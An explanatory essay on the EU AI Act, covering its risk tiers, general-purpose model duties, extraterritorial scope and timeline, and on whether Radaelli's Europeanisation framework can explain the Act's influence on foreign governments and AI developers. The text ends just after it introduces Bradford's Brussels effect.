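# How EU AI Act obligations reach foreign law and AI developers: Radaelli's account of Europeanisation as a guide

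## Background: the AI Act, Europeanisation and transposition

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a European Union law on the sale and use of artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages that run to August 2028. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes it on its overview page, *AI Act*, as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Most of the best-known companies that train AI models are American or Chinese, so much of the industry that the Act regulates is outside the EU. Legislators elsewhere have had to decide what, if anything, to take from it.

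Political scientists use the term "Europeanisation" for the process by which rules, practices and beliefs settled in EU policy-making become part of a country's politics and policy. Claudio Radaelli wrote one of the most widely used definitions with the EU's member states in mind. Whether it can also help explain the AI Act's effects outside the EU depends partly on whom the Act binds, from what date, and what it requires governments to do.

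### What the Act regulates

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. An AI system is a working product, such as a chatbot, a program that sorts job applications or the software in a surgical robot. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is the trained model underneath, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems by other companies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. The Act regulates systems according to the risk they pose and models according to their capabilities. The Commission's 2021 proposal had only the rules for systems. The Parliament and the Council, where member states' ministers sit, added the chapter on GPAI models during the negotiations.

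The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level consists of practices that the Act bans. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A 2026 amendment added the ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

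High-risk systems are the tier below the banned practices. A system can become high-risk because of its use or because of the product that contains it. Annex III of the Act lists fields of use such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services, and the systems it covers are the stand-alone high-risk systems. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a machine (Annex I). Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements.

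Much of the practical detail was supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it complies. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

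The next category covers systems with transparency duties, mainly chatbots and systems that generate images, audio, video or text. These duties are meant to let people know when they are dealing with a machine or looking at something a machine made. The Act treats all other systems as minimal risk and leaves them largely unregulated.

The duties on GPAI models matter most for the large foreign developers. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page of its online edition of the Act, lists four that fall on providers of such models in general:

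- to keep technical documentation, including an account of how the provider trained and tested the model, and to hand it over on request to the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises GPAI providers) or to national authorities;
- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

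Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A provider established outside the Union must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, a person or firm with a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations there (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

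A GPAI model with systemic risk is one with "high impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds and change the threshold as the technology develops. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* adds that the provider may argue in the same notification that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk.

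The added duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* go beyond paperwork. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

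These phrases are general, and a developer could reasonably ask what "state of the art" requires. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is meant to answer that. Providers may rely on it to show compliance, and those that don't must persuade the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The European Parliament points out that the Code, unlike a harmonised standard, brings no presumption of conformity. But as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for GPAI models, so providers do not yet have a harmonised standard to use instead.

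### Whom the Act binds outside the Union

The AI Act applies to some companies established outside the Union. Article 2 sets its scope, and two clauses reach these companies, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. The first binds any provider that places an AI system or a GPAI model on the Union market, or puts a system into service there, wherever the provider is established. The second binds providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

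The Act defines some of these terms. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system other than in a private capacity. Placing on the market means supplying a system or model commercially in the Union for the first time, for distribution or use, whether free or paid. A Californian developer that offers its model free to customers in Lyon has therefore placed it on the EU market.

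The clause on output goes further, because it applies even if the company doesn't offer its system to anyone in Europe. If a recruitment firm in India runs a ranking program on its own servers and emails the shortlist to a client in Madrid, the clause covers the firm. Nobody has supplied the program in Spain, but the client uses its output there.

The clause's reach is less clear. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), published in the journal *Data Protection Ireland*, found a mismatch between Article 2 and the corresponding recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the article requires only that someone use it there. If the Indian firm meant its shortlist for a client in Mumbai, who then forwarded it to Madrid, the firm would be covered under the article's wording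 but not the recital's. In EU law, articles are binding and recitals only help to interpret them. This favours the wider reading, though a court could still use the recital to narrow it.

Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) write in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that the Act binds outside companies if the outcomes of their systems affect EU citizens, but the test does not depend on citizenship. A French citizen using a Canadian chatbot in Toronto does not bring it under the Act, though a Canadian using it in Toulouse may well do so.

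The clause on output also refers only to systems. As the text stands, a foreign developer that keeps its model off the EU market is not bound by the GPAI duties merely because someone in the Union reads text the model generated. It could still come under the rules for systems if it offers a product built on the model and people use that product's output in the Union.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to models developed and used only for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Training a model in Seattle or Hangzhou is therefore not in itself a regulated act. Once the developer places the model on the EU market, however, the documentation has to describe the training, and for a model with systemic risk the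 provider must assess risks that stem from its development as well as from its use. The Act therefore also affects what records developers outside the EU keep during training.

Article 2 can bring a foreign public authority under the Act as a provider or deployer, with an exception for some law-enforcement cooperation, but it does not oblige a foreign state to legislate. The Act can apply to a developer in South Korea without any change to South Korean law, and South Korea can copy the Act even if no Korean developer sells in Europe. Accounts of the EU's influence often treat these two effects as one.

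### When the duties apply

The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the date for older GPAI models, which comes from *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; definitions; AI literacy |
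| 2 August 2025 | Duties on GPAI providers; deadline for member states to name authorities and adopt penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; enforcement of the GPAI duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
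| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, set the last two dates. It postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for regulated products.

GPAI providers had obligations under the Act for a year before the Commission could fine them for breaches. The amended Article 113, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, applied the GPAI chapter from August 2025 but delayed Article 101, which lets the Commission fine the providers. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had its full powers, which Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, summarises as evaluating models, requesting information and corrective measures, and imposing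 sanctions.

The timetable also limits what anyone can yet know about the Act's effects. As of December 2026, the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the GPAI duties apply, but the requirements for high-risk systems, which take up much of the text and commentary, do not yet bind anyone. Any foreign company that has changed its hiring software because of these requirements has done so in preparation, and any foreign legislature that has copied them has done so before European companies had to comply.

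### Directives, regulations and what member states still do

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union defines the two main forms of EU legislation. One of them, the directive, binds each member state to a result but leaves the form and methods to national authorities. The state must then pass its own law by a set deadline, a step called transposition. For example, the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which bears on AI, allows rightholders to reserve their works against text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. Each of the 27 member states had to write its own version of that rule into its copyright statute, and some did so late.

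A regulation does not require transposition. *Article 113 Entry into force and application* states that the AI Act is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Golpayegani and colleagues explain that a regulation needs no further implementing measures from member states and binds private companies operating on the single market as well as governments. Courts in Warsaw and Lisbon therefore apply the same article, without a national statute in between. A duty in a regulation can still refer to rights under a directive. Article 53, for example, requires GPAI providers to have a copyright policy that respects the reservations rightholders make under the 2019 copyright directive.

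So member states do not transpose the AI Act either. But "no further implementing measures" is a little too strong, because they must still set up what the Act requires at national level. Each state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems on its territory, and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that carry out conformity assessments. It must set penalties and notify the Commission of them. By August 2027 it must also have at least one regulatory sandbox running, where companies can test AI systems under supervision.

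Member states have been slow to name their authorities, which they were due to do by 2 August 2025. Around a year later, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their single points of contact, with Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain listed provisionally. The delay affected the law itself. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, cites the late arrival of national governance and conformity assessment frameworks, along with the missing standards, as a reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Member states can evidently be late in implementing a regulation even though they have nothing to transpose.

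This matters for any comparison with countries outside the EU. Much research on Europeanisation grew up around directives, because scholars can study transposition through deadlines, national statutes and sometimes court cases about faulty or missing statutes. The AI Act provides less of this evidence. Its text is the same in every member state, so national differences have to show up elsewhere, such as in how well a government staffs its authority or how readily that authority issues fines. National authorities have little role in supervising GPAI models, since the AI Office supervises the providers directly. The Omnibus expanded the Commission's role further by giving the AI Office sole competence over most systems built on a GPAI model when the same provider or corporate group develops both. American and French developers of large models therefore both deal mainly with the Commission.

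### Radaelli's definition and the question it raises

Radaelli defined Europeanisation in *Whither Europeanization?* (2000), where he complained of concept stretching, because scholars were using the word for so many things that it had begun to explain very little. In his account, Europeanisation is the construction, diffusion and institutionalisation of formal and informal rules, including procedures, policy styles, "ways of doing things" and "shared beliefs and norms". These are "first defined and consolidated" in the making of EU decisions and then enter the logic of domestic debate, political structures and public policy.

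Each of the three nouns picks out something different in the case of the AI Act. Construction is the making and settling of the rule, which covers the negotiations of 2021 to 2024 and also the later work on the Code of Practice, the guidelines and the standards. Diffusion is the rule's spread to other states or organisations, by whatever route. Institutionalisation is the point at which the rule shapes routine conduct and has stopped being only a text. A developer that writes one training summary because its lawyers insist has complied. If its staff draw up such a summary for every model, have a budget for it, and would find it odd to release a model without one, the rule has become institutionalised. (The example is an illustration and not Radaelli's; he was writing about governments and public policy.)

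Under Radaelli's definition, a rule must take shape in EU policy-making before it enters domestic politics, so a country that develops a similar rule itself or takes one from elsewhere has not been Europeanised. Radaelli also distinguished Europeanisation from convergence. Two countries can both absorb an EU rule and end up no more similar than before, and he allowed for outcomes ranging from no change to movement away from the EU model.

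The word "domestic" makes the definition difficult to apply outside the Union. A member state helps to make EU rules through its ministers and its elected members of the European Parliament, and must then follow them under the supervision of the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice. Radaelli could assume that setting. A country outside the Union has no vote on the rules and, unless it has agreed otherwise, no duty to adopt them. The Act binds a foreign AI developer directly when it enters the EU market, but a developer has no parliament, electorate or public policy into which the rules could be incorporated. Applying the definition to either extends it past the cases for which Radaelli wrote it, and a scholar who worried about concept stretching might reasonably object.

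A description of what happens inside the Union might guide a study of what happens outside it in a weak sense, by supplying a list of things to look for in Seoul or San Francisco. The stronger claim, that the same process is at work there, would need evidence that a rule made in Brussels, rather than some other cause, had changed how people abroad argue, organise and decide.

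## The case for using Radaelli's framework outside the Union

Besides defining Europeanisation, Radaelli listed what can change in a country, distinguished four outcomes, described mechanisms that lead to them, and named variables that might explain why one country changes while another does not. Anyone applying his framework to South Korea or to a developer in California will rely mostly on these parts, since the definition only settles what the word covers. They are also most of the reason to use the framework there, because few of the mechanisms depend on EU membership.

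### The definition and its three wordings

Radaelli's *Whither Europeanization?* (2000) refers to rules first settled in the making of "EU decisions". By 2003 he had changed the phrase to "EU public policy and politics". In *The Europeanization of Public Policies* (2008), Saurugger and Radaelli quote the 2003 version and build a special issue of a journal on it. Delori's *The Politics of Europeanization. Lecture critique* (2004), a review of the book containing the 2003 chapter, quotes another version that uses "EU policy process", leaves out "identities" and specifies that domestic discourse can be national or subnational.

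The later wordings are broader because a decision is a formal act, such as a directive or a ruling, whereas policy and politics also include discussion forums, recommendations and habits of thought. Delori explains that other scholars of the time had built their models around authoritative European rules, while Radaelli wanted a broader definition because he thought much of the EU's influence came through less formal means.

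This matters for the AI Act because some of its most detailed content is in the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The Act itself is an EU decision under any reading, but it is debatable whether a voluntary code is one. The later wordings clearly cover the Code, because it came out of EU policy-making.

All three versions list "processes" of (a) construction, (b) diffusion and (c) institutionalisation. Radaelli did not call these stages, though it is natural to read them as a sequence in which a rule is made, then spreads, then becomes established. The best support for that reading is his statement that rules are "first" defined at EU level and "then" incorporated domestically. But those two words distinguish only two points in time, and they are compatible with a rule spreading before it is finished.

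The three stages are useful for sorting evidence, but they shouldn't be expected to occur in order. Saurugger and Radaelli value the definition because it covers the whole life of a policy, including feedback from the national level to the EU, and they object to rival definitions that imply a perfectly linear transmission from one level to another. Delori also reports that Ulrika Mörth, a contributor to the 2003 book, found that one cannot isolate the European level as a separate producer of informal norms. The AI Act has not followed a neat sequence either. In October 2026 its high-risk chapter still lacked most of its standards, though foreign legislators had been able to borrow from the text since the Commission published its proposal in 2021.

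### Concept stretching, and what Europeanisation is not

The phrase "concept stretching" comes from the political scientist Giovanni Sartori. He distinguished a concept's extension, the set of cases it covers, from its intension, the properties a case must have to be included. "Vehicle" covers more objects than "bicycle" because an object needs fewer properties to count as a vehicle. Scholars stretch a concept when they apply it to new cases by dropping some of these properties without saying so, until the concept is too broad to tell cases apart.

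Radaelli's remedy was to break Europeanisation into parts that researchers could check separately.

There was a real risk that the term "Europeanisation" would be stretched. In *Causal Explanation in Studies of Europeanisation*, Exadaktylos and Radaelli (2010) examined 46 political science articles, some chosen because they were often cited and the rest because they were recent. Twenty used one of the classic definitions, four supplied their own, and 22 gave none. Exadaktylos and Radaelli attributed many of the omissions to writers taking a common understanding for granted. That explanation is charitable, because a term is easy to stretch when writers assume its meaning without defining it.

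Radaelli also marked the concept off from three neighbours:

- Convergence means that countries become more alike, which Europeanisation may or may not bring about.
- Harmonisation means reducing the differences between national laws, usually so that firms compete on equal terms. Europeanisation can leave those differences in place, and EU policy sometimes encourages governments to compete through their rules.
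- Integration concerns why states pool their powers in the first place. Europeanisation concerns what happens at home once the common institutions exist.

Radaelli (2004), in *Europeanisation*, describes the concept as a problem in search of an explanation, not a new theory. Saying that Brazil regulated AI because of Europeanisation would therefore explain nothing, even if EU rules did influence Brazil. An explanation needs a mechanism, such as imitation or competition, and evidence that it operated. Exadaktylos and Radaelli make a similar point about measurement, observing that most political scientists treat Europeanisation as a process and measure specific changes, such as those in policy or in the line-up of domestic actors.

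Extending the term "Europeanisation" to a foreign state need not make it less precise, because a researcher can still require that the rule took shape in the EU first and later entered the country's debate, institutions and policy. Applying it to an AI developer is harder because a company has no public policy, so the researcher needs a substitute. Internal procedures, budgets and habits of argument are plausible substitutes, but Radaelli did not propose them.

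### What changes, and how far

Radaelli's framework includes a grid that sets three areas of domestic life in which change may occur against four outcomes: inertia, absorption, transformation and retrenchment. The first area, political structures, includes parliaments, ministries, courts, parties and interest groups. The second, public policy, includes the problems a government takes up, the instruments it uses and the resources it commits. The third, which he called cognitive and normative structures, consists of the beliefs, values and ways of talking through which people understand a policy. A country can occupy several cells at once. For example, it might set up an EU-style AI agency while its politicians still describe AI regulation as a foreign mistake.

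Researchers have studied some parts of the grid more than others. Delori counts half of the 2003 book's empirical chapters as studies of public policy and finds none devoted to cognitive and normative structures. The articles that Exadaktylos and Radaelli reviewed also lean towards policy. This neglect is understandable because beliefs are harder to observe than statutes, but the definition gives both equal standing.

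**Inertia** is the absence of change. In a member state it often takes the form of late transposition or government resistance. Quaglia and Radaelli, in *Italian politics and the European Union*, found that Italian governments of the 1980s responded to EU pressure by delaying implementation. Radaelli expected inertia to become hard to sustain, because the problems it caused would mount until a crisis forced abrupt change. This probably doesn't apply to a country outside the Union, which can ignore the AI Act for decades without facing the Court of Justice.

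**Absorption** means that a state accommodates a new requirement without changing the logic by which it acts. Schimmelfennig (2010), in *Europeanisation Beyond the Member States*, describes a fitting case from outside Europe, though he does not use Radaelli's label. After the 1997 financial crisis, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) moved towards a formal charter and a single market, with the EU as a source of inspiration, but its members kept their practice of informal consultation and guarded their sovereignty as closely as before.

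**Transformation** means that the underlying logic changes. Radaelli's example is monetary policy. Governments that had used interest rates to manage employment came to accept the German view that policy should above all keep prices stable. This was a transformation because they changed their minds about what good monetary policy is, and signing a treaty that required price stability would not have been enough.

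**Retrenchment** is a country's movement away from the EU model. The standard case is Italian road haulage, where EU liberalisation strengthened the domestic coalition against reform. The term is harder to apply outside the Union because it requires a starting point, which a country there may lack. A government retrenches if it drops an AI bill modelled on the Act, but not if it never considered such a bill, even if its ministers strongly criticise the EU.

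The boundary between absorption and transformation is the least secure part of Radaelli's scheme, because someone has to decide what counts as the core. If a developer now documents its training data for the AI Office but chooses the data as before, this seems to be absorption. If its engineers start leaving out sources because listing them would be embarrassing, the logic of a central activity has changed, which suggests transformation. Outsiders might be unable to tell the two cases apart for years.

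### Five mechanisms, one of which needs a legal duty

Radaelli drew his mechanisms partly from Christoph Knill and Dirk Lehmkuhl, who had compared how EU policy worked in different sectors. The mechanisms differ in how much the EU prescribes and in why anyone follows its policies.

Coercion is the most familiar mechanism. The EU prescribes a model, as it often does in environmental policy, and member states must put it in place. Coercion requires that whoever adopts the rule be legally bound to do so. The AI Act binds foreign developers that enter the EU market but not most foreign governments, so in this respect these developers resemble member states more than their own governments do.

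Mimetism is copying without compulsion. Once enough countries have adopted an EU model, it attracts others, which may be unsure what to do and see a ready-made solution. Radaelli added that mimetism works in coordination games but not in cooperation games.

A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a country outside the Union is choosing a format for the technical documentation of AI models, and most of its trading partners use the EU's. If it uses the EU's format too, its firms prepare one set of documents and the country gains 3. If it designs its own, they prepare two sets and it gains 1. Copying is the better choice, and the country has no reason to abandon it later. In a coordination game like this, everyone mainly wants to match what others do.

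Now suppose countries are choosing whether to impose expensive safety tests. Each country gains 3 if all of them impose the tests and 1 if none does. A country that skips the tests while the others impose them gains 4, because it shares in the safety that the others pay for and attracts developers who want to save money. Seeing others impose the tests therefore gives a country a reason to skip them. This is a cooperation game, so the rule will hold only with enforcement or some other change in the payoffs. The AI Act provides a little of this, because a developer that moves to the lax country still has to meet the Act's duties for any model it offers in the EU.

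Regulatory competition starts when the EU opens a market without prescribing what national rules should look like. Firms gain and lose opportunities, and governments adjust their rules so that domestic firms can keep up. In road haulage, again the usual example, governments had to reconsider rules that raised their own hauliers' costs once foreign lorries could compete for domestic loads. Inside the Union, EU law opens the market but does not oblige governments to respond in a particular way. Governments outside the Union can respond to the EU market without being under any duty to do so, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect starts from this point.

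Framing works through weak rules. A directive that demands very little can still help domestic reformers, because they can present their plans as the European solution and as what everyone will eventually have to do. Knill and Lehmkuhl found this in railway policy. Reformers rely on the argument more than on the legal duty, which can be slight or absent. A legislator in a non-member country can therefore cite the AI Act in a committee hearing as easily as one in Austria can.

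Saurugger and Radaelli add two points that matter when foreign politicians cite the EU. Domestic actors sometimes invoke European policy to justify choices they have already made. Even then the reference has effects, because legitimacy is a form of power and opponents may find it hard to reject norms they once endorsed in public. But the tactic depends on the EU being popular. Where people are hostile to the EU, a politician who wants to adopt one of its rules may do better not to mention the rule's origin, and a researcher who counts references to the EU will then underestimate its influence.

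Finally, ideas can converge through repeated contact, without a binding rule. The open method of coordination, which EU leaders adopted at a summit in Lisbon in 2000, has governments compare their performance and learn from one another. Delori describes another case from the 2003 book, in which Alison Harcourt showed that the Commission had set up forums on media markets to win more support for its views. Officials and company staff from outside the Union can attend meetings like these, so this mechanism requires neither a legal duty nor EU membership.

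Of the five mechanisms, only coercion requires that the law bind the party that changes. This is a strong reason to use the framework outside the Union, though a mechanism that can work there may still have only a weak effect.

### Adaptational pressure and the inverted U

Countries exposed to the same mechanism may respond differently. Much of the literature explains this by "goodness of fit". In Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse's version, a misfit between an EU rule and domestic arrangements produces adaptational pressure. Domestic institutions and actors then turn that pressure into change or block it, and the altered country takes part in later EU policy-making.

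Radaelli discussed the possibility that the relation between pressure and change follows an inverted U. When the gap between EU and domestic rules is very small, a country has almost nothing to change. When it is very large, the EU rule is so unfamiliar that the country cannot adapt to it, and inertia follows. Change should be greatest when the gap is moderate.

Suppose an EU law contains 20 rules, and the share of necessary changes a country can push through falls steadily as the number of changes needed rises.

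| Rules on which the country differs | Share it manages to change | Rules changed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 18 | 10% | 1.8 |

The first and last countries change equally little, but for opposite reasons. The peak is exactly in the middle only because of the shares chosen for the example. A country with a strong government might manage large changes, so its peak might come much further along.

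There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on fit. According to Delori, Radaelli accepted the model as valid but disputed how widely it applied, since it assumed authoritative rules and much of EU policy has none. Radaelli also pointed out that change can happen without any misfit. Delori doubts that this second criticism counts against the model, because in the sociological version a small misfit makes change easier, as people adopt what already resembles their own practice. In the 2003 book, Marco Giuliani used quantitative comparisons to challenge the claim that directives penetrate more easily where domestic institutions resemble the EU's. "Beyond Goodness of Fit", the first chapter in *European Research Reloaded* (Holzhacker and Haverland, 2004), offers an account based on preferences instead.

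The case for the inverted U is even weaker outside the Union. A gap between Japanese law and the AI Act puts no pressure on Japan by itself. A country also needs a reason to close the gap, such as trade or a wish to join the EU. Where there is no such reason, the sociological argument may be the better guide, and we would expect countries to borrow mainly from rules that already suit them. Schimmelfennig similarly thinks imitation is more likely where EU governance resonates with a country's existing beliefs and practices. The Act may therefore bring little change to the countries that copy it most readily.

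Radaelli's other explanatory variables apply more readily outside the Union. One is a country's capacity to produce change, which depends heavily on veto players, the actors whose agreement a reform needs. Markus Haverland's study of environmental policy, as Delori summarises it, shows how much they can matter. Groups in both Britain and Germany opposed carrying out an EU policy. The German groups could work through the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, but the British groups had no comparable institution and could not block the policy. The same reasoning applies to an AI bill in any legislature, because a president's veto or a hostile second chamber can stop it however well the text fits existing law.

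Timing also matters. An EU rule that arrives when a government is already planning a reform can decide the outcome or supply the details. If it arrives just after the country has settled the matter, those who fought over it will be reluctant to reopen the debate. Because of the Digital Omnibus, a government that was waiting to see how the AI Act's high-risk rules worked now has to wait until December 2027 at the earliest.

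Radaelli also considered the balance between adoption and implementation. Some policies are nearly complete once they are adopted. A central bank that raises its interest rate needs no inspectors to put the new rate into effect. Other policies, such as workplace safety rules, depend on thousands of later actions by officials and firms, each of which is a chance to delay or weaken the rule.

The AI Act contains duties of both kinds. Publishing a summary of training content is fairly similar to setting an interest rate, since only a handful of developers must publish a document and anyone can check whether they did. The high-risk requirements need assessment bodies, national authorities and trained staff, and the member states' slow start in naming authorities suggests how much can go wrong. A foreign legislature could easily copy both kinds of duty into law, but it would then have to set up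 the institutions that the high-risk requirements need.

### Why the framework might travel

The most direct argument for using the framework outside the EU is that Radaelli allowed for it in his 2000 paper, where he noted that the definition could apply to non-member countries as well as member states. He did not develop the point there, and his examples came overwhelmingly from inside the EU, so the paper offers a reason to try the framework elsewhere more than evidence that it works there.

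Later scholars have used Radaelli's definition outside the Union. Schimmelfennig opens his survey with it and applies it to non-members, from Norway to the countries of Latin America. He proposes four mechanisms of his own, sorted by whether the EU actively promotes its rules or others adopt them unprompted, and by whether outsiders respond to costs and benefits or to a sense of what is appropriate.

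| | The EU promotes its rules | Outsiders act unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | Conditionality: rewards for adopting EU rules | Externalisation: ignoring EU rules would be costly |
| Sense of what is appropriate | Socialisation: the EU persuades and teaches | Imitation: the EU serves as a role model |

This scheme overlaps considerably with Radaelli's. Imitation is close to mimetism, and socialisation resembles the convergence of ideas. Externalisation is similar to regulatory competition in that both work through market incentives. Conditionality has no exact counterpart in Radaelli's list because a member state has already received the main reward, membership. The two schemes were built for different countries, so their similarity is some evidence that the processes are not limited to member states.

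Schimmelfennig's conclusions give less support to the broad reading of Europeanisation. He finds that the EU's influence abroad is strongest where it has market power and where its rules are binding and centrally enforced. Imitation, he writes, produces only "Potemkin villages". His clearest examples are regional organisations such as the Andean Community, which copied the EU's court, its parliament and the supremacy of community law over national law, but never really put them into practice. Mercosur, a later South American bloc, responded to that failure by choosing a looser, intergovernmental structure. His evidence dates from 2010 and mostly concerns institutions, which are harder to copy than a reporting duty for AI developers. Even so, it is a reason to expect less from mimetism than from the mechanisms that involve money.

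The framework still helps describe what happens after a law is adopted, which a theory of market power alone does not. A country may pass a law resembling the AI Act because its firms export to Europe, but that does not show whether the law then changed anyone's conduct. Radaelli's outcomes distinguish a law that nobody applies from one that changes how officials think. They also let a researcher record failures. A study that looks only for successful exports of EU rules will find some, but it cannot show how rare they are.

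The framework is also useful because it looks at particular policies. Bulmer and Radaelli (2004), in *The Europeanisation of National Policy?*, found that the EU's impact on its own members varied widely by policy area. States had lost much of their freedom of action in trade and monetary policy, while the effect on health care and employment was fragmented, and most areas lay somewhere between. The AI Act covers bans, product safety, transparency and the supervision of a few very large models. These are unlikely to spread abroad equally well, so it makes more sense to examine each duty separately than the Act as a whole.

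### Starting from Brussels or starting at home

Researchers can look for Europeanisation from the top down or from the bottom up. In a top-down design, they start with an EU rule, compare it with domestic arrangements, and then look for changes that followed. In a bottom-up design, they start with the actors, problems and policies in a country before the EU rule existed, follow them forward, and look for the cause of each change. That cause may be the EU, but it may also be an election, a scandal or a rule from elsewhere.

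The weakness of the top-down design is that researchers tend to find the effect they are looking for. If a country's law changes after the AI Act and comes to resemble it, the Act looks like the cause. Radaelli and Pasquier (2006), in *Encounters with Europe*, argue for the bottom-up approach but suggest combining it with the top-down one.

Italian regional policy shows why it matters where an analysis starts. In the 1990s Italy replaced its policy for the poorer south with one that clearly drew on the regional policy the EU had launched in 1988. Baudner and Bull (2004) say this looks like outright Europeanisation, but argue that looking only at the outcome from the top down gives limited insight into the process, and that researchers have to trace the change over time from the domestic side.

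Quaglia and Radaelli used both designs on Italian politics and found that the response depended on who governed. Centre-left governments between 1996 and 2001 used EU pressure to advance reforms. Silvio Berlusconi's government, from 2001 to 2006, tried to reduce high pressure at its source rather than adapt to it. Quaglia and Radaelli judge the EU's influence in the Berlusconi years to have been limited, "although not trivial". A study that looked only at EU rules would have had trouble explaining why Italy's responses differed so much, since the pressure came from the same Union throughout.

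Most research has not met this standard. Of the 46 articles in Exadaktylos and Radaelli's review, 27 tested a causal hypothesis, and only 12 of those compared it with a rival explanation. Exadaktylos and Radaelli suspected from the outset that more rigorous study designs would make Europeanisation harder to find. Just nine of the articles looked at countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland. Anyone applying this literature in Seoul or San Francisco would therefore be relying on young methods and few comparable cases.

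Yannis Papadopoulos's Swiss study, published in the issue that Saurugger and Radaelli introduced, offers a helpful model. He compared economic regulation, which the EU had strongly influenced, with social policy, which the EU had hardly touched. If Swiss decision-making changed in both, the EU was probably not the main cause. A similar comparison is possible for AI, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. If a non-member state tightened its testing rules for civilian and military AI in the same year and in the same way, the Act would be a poor explanation for either change, and a researcher should look first for a shared domestic or international cause.

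A bottom-up study of a developer would begin with its practices before the Commission proposed any duties for its kind of model. If a company already ran adversarial tests in 2020, the Act, which became law in 2024, did not cause it to start. The Act might still have changed how the company recorded the tests, whom it told about them, or whether it delayed a release because of them. These smaller effects are much easier to establish than the claim that the EU made developers test their models.

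### What would count as evidence

Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. This duty is a good test because it is specific and the AI Office supervises it directly. Older fields such as aviation and cybersecurity also have incident reporting, so a researcher has to show that a foreign version of the duty came from the EU and not from those fields.

The table applies Radaelli's three terms to this duty. The column for developers goes beyond what he wrote. In both columns, construction takes place in the EU, and outsiders can at most take part in it.

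| | In a state outside the Union | In a developer outside the Union | What would not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Officials comment on EU drafts, and the EU then settles the duty in the Act and the Code of Practice | Staff contribute to the drafting of the Code's provisions on incidents | A rule that the state or developer already had and the EU later borrowed |
| Diffusion | A bill requires developers to report serious incidents, and its drafters cite the Act or reuse its definitions | The developer signs the Code or writes a procedure for reporting to the AI Office | A similar duty whose drafters worked from aviation or cybersecurity law |
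| Institutionalisation | An agency has the staff and money to handle reports and acts on them; politicians argue about how to improve the duty and no longer about whether to have it | Engineers report incidents as a matter of routine, including for models not sold in the EU, and managers change release plans because of what they learn | A statute with no agency to receive the reports, or a procedure that staff ignore when an incident occurs |

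## The case that access to the EU market explains more

A Californian developer could apply the EU's incident-reporting procedure to every model it sells, including those it sells only in America, even if no one in Washington had debated the rule. Radaelli wrote about governments, so his framework offers little help with such a case. Anu Bradford of Columbia University proposed an explanation that does not depend on the developer's home government. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she argued that the EU sets rules for much of the world just by regulating its own market, because large companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to run the business differently in each place.

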